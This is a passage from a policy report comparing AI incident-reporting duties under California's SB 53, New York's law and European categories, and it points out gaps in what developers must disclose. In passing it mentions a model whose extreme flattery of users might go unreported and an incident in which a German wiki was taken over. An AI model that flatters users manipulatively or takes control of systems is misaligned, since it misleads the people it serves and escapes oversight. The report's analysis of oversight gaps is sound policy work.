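| One user dies and the model contributed | Probably a report within 10 days | Probably no report | Probably no report |

The European categories also have gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the takeover of the German wiki was not clearly either a security breach or serious harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a risk area, so the company might consider extreme flattery when it assesses a model, but that is not the same as a duty to report flattery after release.

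The reports that the American laws require would also contain little about causes. CounselStack's copy of California's law lists four items for a report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. IRMI gives the same four for New York. Neither list includes the suspected cause or the number of answers affected. Members of the public can also file reports in both states.

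California requires some information about models that the public can't yet use. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, large developers must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries could cover a model like the one that OpenAI paused, but not milder misbehavior that carries no catastrophic risk.

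SB 53's transparency measures stop short of full public visibility (CalMatters, 2025). The incident reports that developers file are exempt from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services will instead publish an anonymized annual summary. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Without the names of models and developers, outsiders will struggle to match an incident in the summary with users' complaints or a system card.
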